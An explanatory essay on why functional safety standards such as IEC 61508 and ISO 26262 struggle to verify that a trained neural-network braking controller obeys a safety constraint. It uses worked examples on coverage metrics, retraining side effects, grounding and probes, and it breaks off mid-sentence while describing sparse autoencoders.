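# Functional safety standards and learned controllers: why it is hard to verify that a trained network obeys a safety constraint

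## What functional safety requires and what a learned controller is

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Thick insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. The example comes from IEC (2004), a basic guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508. Engineers use that standard for railway signalling, radiotherapy machines, emergency shutdown in chemical plants and many other applications. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

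Both standards developed around software that one person writes and another can read. A learned controller instead maps inputs to commands through a large set of numbers, which developers fit to data or to a reward. The standards' requirements and the nature of these numbers together explain why it is hard to verify that the controller obeys a safety constraint.

### From a hazard to a safety case

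Suppose a controller decides when to brake as a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road. The safety work begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is a vehicle moving too fast to stop in the remaining distance. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), which goes through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, describes the steps that follow. Engineers set a safety goal, or top-level safety requirement, for each hazard. In this example, the goal is that the vehicle must not brake too late to avoid hitting the obstacle. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally separate requirements for hardware and software.

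Numbers come in at the technical level. Let d be the gap to the obstacle in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and a = 6 m/s² the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver. Under full braking the vehicle needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The slack is whatever remains of the gap after that:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The safety constraint is h ≥ 0 at all times. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the stopping distance is 225/12 = 18.75 m. A gap of 25 m leaves 6.25 m of slack. With a gap of 15 m, the slack is −3.75 m and no braking command can prevent a collision.

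This constraint concerns the vehicle, whereas a controller only issues commands, so the engineers also need a rule for the commands: when h ≤ 0, demand full braking. A short calculation connects the two. While the vehicle cruises at constant speed, the gap shrinks by v metres every second and the stopping distance stays the same, so h falls at a rate of v. Under full braking the stopping distance shrinks too, at a rate of (v/a) × a = v, exactly as fast as the gap, and h stops changing. A vehicle that starts with positive slack and brakes fully at the moment h reaches zero therefore keeps h at zero and halts right at the obstacle. (This supposes brakes that bite instantly. A delay of 0.2 s at 15 m/s would use up 3 m, and a real requirement would add a margin for it.)

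In conventional software, the rule takes about one line of code. The program commands full braking if d ≤ v²/12. A reviewer can compare that line with the requirement and see that they match.

ISO 26262 arranges software development as a V, with the code at the bottom. Each design step down the left arm adds detail, and reviewers verify it against the specification one step up. The tests run up the right arm, starting with single units, then units working together, and finally the whole software against its safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard. Coding guidelines and design rules are meant to prevent faults. Reviews, analyses and tests are meant to find the faults that get in, and fault-tolerance techniques to stop any that remain from causing a failure.

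The last product is the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards and safety goals, the path of refinement from goals to software requirements, and the results of verification and testing. In the braking example an assessor could start from the one line of code, go up to the command rule, from there to h ≥ 0, then to the safety goal and the hazard, and read every link on the way. ISO 26262 makes a safety case mandatory. IEC 61508 is looser: IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, mentions a safety case in a note as one way to show that a system meets the requirements. (The edition in force dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third early in 2027.)

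### Integrity levels and the two kinds of failure

The rigour this requires depends on the risk. For every safety function, IEC 61508 separates what the function must do from how dependably it must do it. The 2004 guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment then determines the safety integrity level (SIL) from how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or an amputated hand) and how often people lift the cover. In this example, the level is SIL 2.

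Each of the four levels stands for a range of risk reduction. According to an IEC overview (2022), a SIL 1 function cuts the risk by a factor between 10 and 100, and each higher level multiplies both ends of that range by ten, up to a factor between 10,000 and 100,000 for SIL 4. If a hazard would kill one person roughly every 10 years, a SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would reduce that to one death roughly every 800 years.

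A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the brake, so software has no SIL of its own. People still speak of "SILn software", which Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, a repost of a 2005 IEC explanation, treats as shorthand for software developed using techniques appropriate to a particular safety function at that level.

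ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards below A are classed as QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control. A risk assessment assigns an ASIL to a hazard, and the safety goal for that hazard inherits the level, as does every requirement engineers derive from the goal. If they rate late braking at ASIL D, the requirement behind a single line of braking code is also ASIL D.

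Safety functions fail in two ways. Random hardware failures come from physical wear, such as a corroded relay contact or a failed memory cell. No one can predict when a given part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of parts is stable enough to measure. Systematic failures have a fixed cause in design or development, which can be removed only by changing the design or the process. Suppose a programmer forgets to square the speed when calculating stopping distance. At 15 m/s, the code computes 1.25 m instead of 18.75 m, and every vehicle with that code brakes too late in the same situations. Such faults may need a trigger, and the ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, lists particular combinations of inputs and environmental conditions among the triggers.

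Before safety functions ran on software, engineers worried mostly about wear. Programmable systems shifted the worry to systematic failures, which is why integrity levels exist, according to the IEC overview. The overview also reports an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. In about two thirds of the cases, then, the fault was present before the system went into service. The sample is small and comes from process plants and machinery, so I would not rely on the exact shares, but the large share of specification faults matters for what follows.

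The standards require numerical measures of hardware safety. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, notes that these calculations exclude systematic failures, which manufacturers address through rigorous development processes. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. According to the text that Omron reposts, engineers do not widely accept conventional reliability analysis for such failures. Testing alone cannot rule out these failures either, because complex systems have far more possible behaviours than anyone can test.

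Yet the targets are numerical. The IEC draft lets developers claim a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single system in continuous operation, or one in about 114,000 years. It states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows the claim if the developers have met all the requirements. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 follows the same principle that adequately rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

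No one has derived a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from a list of reviews and coding rules. The draft bases its requirements on industrial experience and judgement. That is reasonable as long as new software resembles the software that experience came from and reviews can find its faults. Both conditions are in doubt for a learned controller.

### Weights, layers and training

The learned controllers at issue here are neural networks. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe the parts in a review of 83 research papers. A network consists of simple computing units in layers. Each unit multiplies every one of its inputs by a number, the weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. It then applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers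 alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The network's first layer takes the sensor values, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the command. The numbers that the middle layers compute are the learned representation. In ordinary code, a programmer decides that a variable named "stopping distance" holds the stopping distance. A unit inside a network instead holds whatever quantity helped during training, which may closely follow the stopping distance or some combination of speed and gap that has no name.

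Training sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the developers collect examples, such as many combinations of gap and speed, each with the correct braking command. An algorithm runs the examples through the network, measures the error, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce it, applies the changes and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands in a simulator or a real process and receives a reward based on the results, instead of correct answers to copy. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make commands that lead to higher rewards more likely. For the braking controller, the reward might include a large penalty for a collision and a small one for braking hard unnecessarily.

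If all training takes place during development, the weights stay fixed afterwards and the network gives the same output for the same input. Its errors are then systematic failures in the sense of IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, defines such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". A wrong weight fits that description as well as a missing square does. Repair is another matter: there is no faulty line to correct, and retraining can change the behaviour in situations that were fine before. (Some networks go on learning in service, which makes analysis before release much less useful. The braking controller is not one of them.)

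### Two versions of the braking controller

A network's inputs strongly affect how easy it is to check its commands against the requirement. Version A of the braking controller receives two numbers, d and v, measured by other equipment. The requirement uses the same two quantities, so anyone can compute h from the input and determine which command is correct.

Version B receives only an image, which here can be a stack of a few successive camera frames, since a single frame reveals almost nothing about speed. Its input is hundreds of thousands of brightness values, none of which is the gap or the speed. Developers usually build such a controller as a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so can detect a feature wherever it appears. The situation on the road still determines whether h ≤ 0, but there is no known formula for calculating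 this from the pixels.

A network that takes in images can report an obstacle and its estimated distance, and leave the braking decision to ordinary code. Reviewers can check that code in the usual way, even though the estimate may be wrong. An end-to-end system turns raw sensor data into driving commands without having to produce an explicit distance estimate. Version B is a small example of that design. Zhang and Li called the decision-making part of deep-learning vehicles almost a black box.

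### "For all permitted inputs"

Constraint conformance means that a controller satisfies its safety constraint over the whole range of use, and not only on tested cases. For the braking controller, it takes this form:

for all permitted inputs x: if h(x) ≤ 0, the command is full braking

In version A, the permitted inputs might be every combination of a speed from 0 to 30 m/s and a gap from 0 to 100 m. A wrong command for any one of these inputs makes the statement false.

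An average score answers another question. A small network shows how far apart the two can be. Let a controller demand full braking whenever the gap d is no larger than

b(v) = (5/6)·max(0, v) + (5/3)·max(0, v − 10) + (5/3)·max(0, v − 20) − 25/24

These are three ReLU units and a constant. ReLU units produce straight segments, so b(v) approximates the curve v²/12 with three straight lines, and the fit is fairly good. Over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, its braking point is off by 0.63 m on average and by at most about 1.04 m. At 15 m/s it brakes 1.04 m early, which is harmless. But at 10 m/s the vehicle needs 8.33 m to stop and the controller does not brake until the gap is 7.29 m, so the vehicle reaches the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. The same happens at 20 m/s. The controller brakes too late at roughly 29% of speeds in the range.

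Removing the constant 25/24 makes the controller brake slightly sooner at every speed. It now brakes exactly on time at 10 and 20 m/s and up to 2.08 m early at other speeds. Its average error more than doubles, to 1.39 m, but it now conforms. A training procedure that rewards a small average error would select the version that hits the obstacle. Developers can and should penalise late braking more heavily than early braking, but training still averages that penalty over examples.

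With three units, a person can determine conformance by hand, by comparing three straight lines with a parabola. This is impractical with thousands of units, but the question is still exact for version A, because the inputs have known limits and a formula gives the correct command for each one. For version B, "all permitted inputs" means every image the camera could record within the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which the developers intend the system. Nobody knows how to write down this set of images, or the subset for which h ≤ 0.

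## Why the usual software checks do not carry over to a trained network

A reviewer can approve the one-line braking program because the line has the same form as the requirement. The usual checks on safety software all rely on some version of this match between a piece of code and a piece of intended behaviour. A trained network's weights determine when it brakes. Its code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, and would be much the same in a network that sorts photographs.

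ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, therefore treats the software libraries that run a network separately from the model itself. According to its annex on IEC 61508, coding standards apply to the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. Even if the libraries pass every check, the developer has not verified when the vehicle will brake.

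### Inspection, walkthroughs and static analysis

Inspectors read code against its design, and in a walkthrough they follow it step by step for chosen inputs. Both methods rely on parts that a reader can understand separately. If a programmer writes v/12 instead of v²/12, a reader can spot the mistake without looking at the rest of the program. But nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.83 is right without knowing the other weights it works with. A person can still manage this for the three-unit controller. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) combined a literature review with workshops among Swedish automotive engineers. They point out that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and they conclude that source code review does not apply to such networks. A walkthrough would produce a very long list of unnamed intermediate numbers.

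ISO 26262 also has rules that make code easier to inspect, such as naming conventions and a ban on using one variable name for two things. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, judged about 40% of the standard's techniques for single software units inapplicable to learned components, because they are about code. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the techniques suit languages such as C and Java, and Salay and colleagues note that they also make it hard to accept functional programming, a mature way to write software. A network has no variable names to confuse, so it doesn't need that rule, but it also lacks the readability that the rule protects.

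Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They trace the order in which statements can execute (control flow) and the route of each value through the program (data flow), and can report, for example, a variable the program reads before setting or a branch that no input can reach. For a typical network, the control flow is the same for every input and nearly every input number affects every output, so these facts do not distinguish a good braking controller from a bad one. Salay and Czarnecki also count solvers that check a property of a whole network as static analysis. These solvers can establish much more, but they need an exact statement of the property, which nobody has for version B.

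### Unit tests and their pass mark

A unit test supplies inputs to one small piece of software and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The tester does not have to understand how the piece works, so most of the method carries over to a trained network. According to Salay and Czarnecki, testers can check a network's interfaces and resource use as they would for any other unit, and they can inject faults by changing weights at random. Tests based on requirements work only for the behavior that the specification covers.

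It is less clear what the unit is. In version B, one network does everything from pixels to braking command, and Salay and colleagues argue that such a design no longer has a unit level in the conventional sense. (An annex of ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, takes up the question of software units in networks.)

The pass mark is also a problem. ISO 26262 expects a unit to deliver its specified functionality at every ASIL, so Salay and Czarnecki conclude that each failure on the test set is serious. A very low failure rate would be acceptable in hardware, but not in software, because a programmer can eliminate every error on a known input. Networks usually get some test cases wrong. If a network handles 9,980 of 10,000 test images correctly, its developers may have no way to repair the 20 failures one by one.

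A network can also pass its tests for the wrong reason. It might brake for the obstacles in the test images only because all of them cast a dark shadow on the road. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to find out why each test passed or failed, which requires being able to interpret the network.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers use code coverage to judge whether their tests are complete. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach. ISO 26262 also lists a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

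The three-unit controller with the constant 25/24 brakes too late at 29% of speeds. Its program computes three sums, replaces negative ones with zero and compares the gap with the result b(v). At 15 m/s, the first two sums are positive and the third is negative, so a single run takes both branches of the ReLU code. The controller correctly brakes when the gap is 15 m and correctly does not brake when it is 50 m. These two tests reach 100% branch coverage, and also 100% MC/DC because each decision contains only one condition, but they do not reveal the late braking.

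Two tests would also be enough for full coverage of the one-line program, but the reviewer has read that program's formula. Coverage is more informative in longer programs. Programmers who want different behaviour on wet roads write a branch for it, and branch coverage then shows whether any test involved a wet road. TR 5469 explains that testing conventional software is efficient because the program's structure corresponds to some degree to the problem's structure, and that most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence.

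In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured how easily tests reach full code coverage of a network. Ten randomly chosen test inputs executed 100% of the lines of code for each of 15 networks, three of them for driving. Line coverage is a weaker measure than branch coverage. They proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. The same ten inputs reached only 2.5% to 3.9% neuron coverage on the driving networks. For three networks that recognise handwritten digits, even the full test set of 10,000 images reached only 58% to 84%.

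Pei and colleagues argue that each unit tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so the share of active units indicates how many of the network's learned rules the tests have exercised. But a measure that is harder to satisfy than code coverage can still miss the fault. With a threshold of zero, a single test at 25 m/s activates all three units in the three-unit controller, which gives 100% neuron coverage. Researchers soon proposed finer versions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each unit's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With three sections per unit, tests at 5, 15, 22, 25 and 28 m/s cover all nine. The controller brakes in time at each of these speeds, so the tests miss the fault at 10 and 20 m/s.

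Most experiments on larger networks have had similar results. The 2019 paper gives its result for robustness in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage metrics with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment on a learned controller in which high neuron coverage was not associated with high reward. The controller played Mountain Car, a simple game about driving an underpowered car up a hill. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small game and because reward measures how well the controller plays rather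 than how many faults a test set can find.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports a result more favourable to neuron coverage. Earlier work had found that searches guided by coverage uncover fewer defects than searches that use the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with its input. But Yang and colleagues found that retraining networks with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided tests had uncovered, so coverage may help testers find errors that other searches miss. An assessor still cannot use it to judge when the tests are complete, which is the purpose of code coverage in ISO 26262.

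Researchers have kept proposing new coverage metrics. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists examples from 2017 to 2025, including criteria for networks that control a physical system continuously. Only one metric, NLC, met all eight design requirements in one published set. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concluded that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. NLC's values have no upper limit, so testers cannot aim for 100% coverage.

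### Traceability

Traceability lets an assessor follow the one-line braking program back to the hazard. It also exposes code that has no corresponding requirement, which may do something nobody intended.

The first verification problem listed in clause 9.2 of TR 5469 is that a trained network has no specification written in advance. Developers instead choose training data and a loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. The data contain the required behaviour only implicitly, so an assessor has no individual statements to trace. Developers can record which examples they collected for which requirement, such as all the scenes with a stationary obstacle, but they cannot trace those examples to particular weights, because training combines the effects of all the examples in the same weights.

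Salay and Czarnecki explain that the training data cannot serve as the specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so a training set that matches ordinary traffic may contain few of them. Successful training does not count as verification either, because training only fits the network to the examples, as far as the network and the algorithm allow.

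### Retraining and change-impact analysis

Before engineers change one part of a conventional program, they carry out a change-impact analysis, listing everything that depends on that part. After the change, they re-verify only that part and whatever the change affects. The method works because programmers have kept the parts separate.

In conventional safety software, engineers assign one or more mitigations to each risk and usually design them not to interfere with each other, so they can check each one separately. In a learned system, a mitigation may consist of extra training data for a particular risk. Its effect on the network is uncertain, developers cannot test it separately, and the added data can affect how the network handles other risks. TR 5469 calls this problem non-separability.

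For example, the three-unit controller without the constant 25/24 conforms to the constraint but brakes up to 2.08 m early. At 5 m/s it starts braking 4.17 m before the obstacle, although 2.08 m would be enough, and drivers complain. In code, an engineer could add a special case for low speeds and show that braking at higher speeds is unchanged. The network's developers instead add a training example with the correct braking point for 5 m/s.

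Suppose the training algorithm removes this error in a single step by changing each number in proportion to its influence on the answer. Only the first unit is active at 5 m/s, so the step lowers that unit's weight from 0.83 to 0.43 and the constant from 0 to −0.08. The controller now brakes exactly on time at 5 m/s. But the first unit is also active at every other speed, and the controller now brakes too late at every speed above 5 m/s. From 20 m/s, it brakes 8.1 m too late and hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

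Real training takes much smaller steps and mixes new examples with old ones, which limits the damage. The cause remains, because no weight in this controller affects only its behaviour at 5 m/s. In a large network, developers would not know in advance where to look for side effects.

Pei and colleagues tested how small changes in training data affect a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it on 60,000 images, trained variants on slightly different numbers of images, and searched for inputs on which a variant and the original disagreed. When the training sets differed by 100 images, or 0.17%, the search found a disagreement after 616 steps on average. With a difference of 10,000 images, it took 257 steps. With a difference of one image, the search found nothing within 1,000 steps, so the effects of a small change are not always easy to find. The experiment also does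 not show how many correct answers became wrong, because a disagreement can also mean that the variant corrected an error. It does show that a small change in the data can alter answers that nobody meant to change.

Retraining can change a network's internal structure even more than its answers. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network from the same data, and that networks that behave similarly may have very different weights. This makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. A change-impact analysis of a retrained network would have to list the whole network as affected, and developers would have to validate all of it again. The annex of TR 5469 rates impact analysis as applicable to AI, but the annex covers only Class I, the AI techniques to which existing safety standards can apply.

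Developers sometimes have to retrain a network because of drift, another problem described in clause 9.2. Training data reflect the conditions at the time of collection, and roads, vehicles and weather change afterwards. The remedy is to retrain and update the network, but each update raises the problem of side effects again. Clause 9.2 also mentions that people often describe AI outputs as unpredictable, even though the algorithm is deterministic. For a network with fixed weights, this means engineers cannot predict the output without running the network, and checks that look inside the software become less effective.

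### How much of ISO 26262 remains

Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss, which they attribute to two obstacles. The first is the lack of a specification, which is common in perception. Their example is that nobody can completely define a pedestrian by rules. The second is non-interpretability, where people cannot read the finished model. They note that this varies between kinds of model. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasts, for example, each node can stand for something with a name, such as temperature or type of precipitation.

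For the verification methods and the testing methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the part on software, they asked which would still apply if one of the obstacles were present. Verification here means checking the design and implementation against the specification, mostly without running the software. For each ASIL a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 otherwise. The weight R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it. Suppose there were only three verification methods: inspection, which is highly recommended, and walkthroughs and formal verification, which are recommended. If nobody can read the implementation, only formal verification still applies, and the score is 1/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25.

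Averaged over the four ASILs, the actual scores are:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification available, implementation unreadable | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| No specification, implementation readable | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The scores barely vary between the ASILs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. If the implementation is unreadable, about three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, because most of them require someone to read and understand the software. Almost all the testing methods still apply, because a tester can compare outputs with expected results without looking inside the software. If there is no specification from which to derive expected results, about half the testing methods are lost. Half the verification methods are lost too, but a readable implementation still helps. For example, people know what a pedestrian looks like, so they could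 recognise bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector even without a written specification.

Many learned components face both obstacles, and the table has no row for them. A method that needs neither a specification nor a readable implementation must be among those that remain in each row, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can be left. Version A seems to belong in the first row, since h gives the correct command for every input. But Salay and Czarnecki also propose that developers must program any safety requirement they can specify completely, as long as a programmed component is acceptable. Under that rule, version A should not be a network. The components that need learning will usually have a partial specification at best, so the 0.97 for testing is optimistic for them.

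The scores measure how many methods apply, weighted by the standard's recommendations, not how many faults the methods find. Tests can be fully applicable and still leave most situations untried, and how much testing would be enough is a separate problem. C(m) is also a yes-or-no judgement by two researchers, although Borg and colleagues, after holding workshops with engineers, similarly concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks.

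The assessment also assumes that learned components sit inside a conventional architecture and leaves out end-to-end systems, so it does not cover version B. Its exact figures apply only to the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. Borg and colleagues expected the second edition, which followed in 2018, to extend the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. That extension would not affect the scores, but any change to the lists of methods or their recommendations could.

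### Large programs are hard to read too

Someone could object that it is unfair to reject a network for being unreadable, because nobody reads a large conventional program in full either. A vehicle's software can run to millions of lines, and assessors accept it even though reviewers miss faults.

No single person understands all of such a program, but ISO 26262 addresses the problem of size by having developers divide the program. According to Salay and colleagues, the standard requires developers to restrict the size of components and to keep the functions within each one closely related. One reviewer can then check a component against its specification, a second can check another component, and a third can check how they fit together. The argument for the whole program rests on these separate reviews.

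A network's layers do not divide it in the same way. No layer has its own safety requirement, so reviewers cannot approve the network one layer at a time. Researchers might identify parts of a trained network with distinct functions, but Salay and colleagues warn that this structure arises during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. After such a change, reviewers would have to start their review again.

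So the objection counts against size as the reason for the difference between the two kinds of software, but the difference remains. If every part of a badly structured program depends on every other part, a small change can have effects anywhere, much as in a network, and assessors should be just as wary of it. A very small network can be easier to check than an ordinary program. TR 5469 suggests that developers of learned components limit the number of units, connections or layers where the standard would limit lines of code. That is realistic for a controller like version A, which takes in two numbers. But version B has to process hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a network that can do this will be far too large to check by reading.

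## The gap between the terms of a requirement and the features a network learns

The braking constraint uses the gap d and the speed v, but version B can turn camera frames into a braking command without any of its intermediate values being equal to d or v.

Simple geometry suggests another quantity that it could learn to use instead. An obstacle of width W at distance d appears in the image with width s = fW/d, where f is the camera's focal length. As the vehicle approaches at speed v, this width grows at a rate of fWv/d². Dividing the width by its growth rate gives

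s / (ds/dt) = d/v

The time to contact, d/v, is the number of seconds until impact at the current speed v, where d is the gap to the obstacle. A network can compute it from a few frames without values for the gap, the speed or the obstacle's size. The constraint requires full braking when d ≤ v²/12, or equivalently when d/v ≤ v/12. At 15 m/s, the threshold for the time to contact is 1.25 s.

Suppose most of the training images come from speeds around 15 m/s, and the network learns to brake whenever the time to contact falls to 1.25 s. It brakes at the right time at 15 m/s and early at lower speeds. At 25 m/s the vehicle needs 52 m to stop, but the network does not brake until the gap is 31 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at almost 16 m/s. Time to contact is a sensible feature for the network to learn, but the requirement uses a different one.

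### The grounding problem

Engineers could try to close the gap from the other side and write the requirement in terms of the image. Salay and Czarnecki show where this leads with a pedestrian detector. An image I contains a pedestrian if some object in it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. In logical notation, the condition is roughly

∃ l₁, l₂, a₁, a₂, t, k in I: Leg(l₁) ∧ Leg(l₂) ∧ Arm(a₁) ∧ Arm(a₂) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(k) ∧ Connected(l₁, l₂, a₁, a₂, t, k)

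The formula looks exact, but nobody can check it against an array of pixels without defining a leg, which is as hard to define as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The braking constraint has the same problem, because measuring "the gap to the obstacle" requires first working out which pixels belong to the obstacle. In version A, other equipment does this before the controller receives its two numbers.

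Salay and Czarnecki consider obstacles easier than pedestrians because ordinary programmed software can detect them with suitable sensors such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). That doesn't help version B, which has only a camera.

Their partial remedy is a partial specification, a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy even though it may leave several outputs open. One form pairs a precondition with a postcondition. For a network F,

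for all inputs I: if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post

The braking constraint already has this form, with h ≤ 0 as the precondition and full braking as the postcondition, but no program can evaluate h ≤ 0 from the pixels. A program can easily check whether every frame is completely black, and engineers could require a controlled stop in that case, but that rule would cover only a failed camera.

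For networks that answer yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki propose sufficient and necessary conditions:

sufficient: if I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes
necessary: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C

Fitting the description with limbs is sufficient for being a pedestrian but not necessary, because someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a car may not fit it. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall is necessary but not sufficient. Height is also harder to measure than it sounds. An object's height in the image depends on its distance, so a single camera system must estimate the distance first.

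An invariance requires that some change g to the input leaves the output alone:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a pedestrian who moves one pixel to the right is still a pedestrian. For the braking controller, the transformation g could mirror every frame from left to right, which changes neither the gap nor the speed. This avoids the grounding problem, because a program can mirror any image and compare the two commands without knowing where the obstacle is. Invariances alone are weak evidence of safety, though, because a controller that never brakes satisfies all of them. Engineers also have to choose them carefully, because snow on the road should change when a vehicle brakes, even though falling snow should not change whether a detector finds a pedestrian.

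Salay and Czarnecki also suggest specification languages closer to images, such as the deformable part model, which describes a body as flexibly connected parts. A program can match these parts against pixels, and a person can inspect them. Developers still train such a model partly from examples, so some of the specification is learned.

### Probes and concepts

If engineers cannot express the requirement in pixels, they can look for its terms inside the network. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To look for speed, developers leave the trained network unchanged, run it on images for which they know the true speed, and record the outputs u₁, u₂, … of the units in one layer. They then fit a weighted sum of these outputs to the known speeds:

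estimated speed = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + b

Finally, they test the formula on new images. If it estimates the speed well, that layer contains the speed in a form a simple sum can extract. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies such probes at every layer of a network that generates driving scenarios. The first layer with a good fit indicates where in the network a quantity emerges.

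Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, looked for representations of speed in vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. They fitted probes on 6,000 samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and tested them on other drives. For the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera, the probes were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, while the same models' written answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. The median speed in the test drives was 20.2 km/h. The speeds of other vehicles were much harder to extract.

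So a network can contain a fairly good estimate of its speed and still make poor use of it when producing an answer. A successful probe of version B would therefore show that the speed is available in some layer, but the braking command may still depend on something else. Winter and colleagues also found that the order of the frames made little difference to the models' answers, which suggests that the models relied on cues other than motion, such as the kind of road in the picture.

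Accuracy is another limit. At 15 m/s, a speed estimate that is 5 km/h too low shortens the calculated stopping distance from 18.75 m to about 15.4 m. The 5 km/h figure is an average error over one set of drives, so the error on any given image could be larger.

Concept-based methods start from examples instead of measurements. To look for "brake lights on", developers collect images with and without lit brake lights and find the direction in a layer's outputs that best separates the two groups. They then shift the layer's outputs slightly in that direction, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much the braking command changes. Unlike a plain probe, this tests whether the later layers use the information.

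The choice of examples matters because lit brake lights in ordinary traffic usually belong to a vehicle that is close, so the direction might represent closeness instead. Simulated images can help because developers can switch on the lights without changing anything else. Winter and colleagues cite work by Theodoridis and colleagues that combined probes with altered images from the driving simulator CARLA.

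### Features spread over many units

Networks are harder to read because single units take part in several unrelated features. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which examines end-to-end driving models, gives the usual explanation that a network often learns more features than it has dimensions to hold them. Researchers call this superposition.

Two units are enough to show how it works. Let them store three features as three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

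obstacle = (1, 0), crosswalk = (−0.5, 0.87), bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two units' outputs by that feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If only the obstacle is present, the outputs are (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for the obstacle and 0 for the other two features. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If an obstacle stands on a crosswalk, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5. A controller that brakes when the obstacle reading exceeds 0.7 would not brake. Someone looking only at the first unit would see 1 for the obstacle and −0.5 for either of the others, and could not tell what it measures.

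Sparse autoencoders try to separate such features again. An autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rebuild the outputs x of one layer from a list of candidate features z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x)), rebuilt x = W₂z

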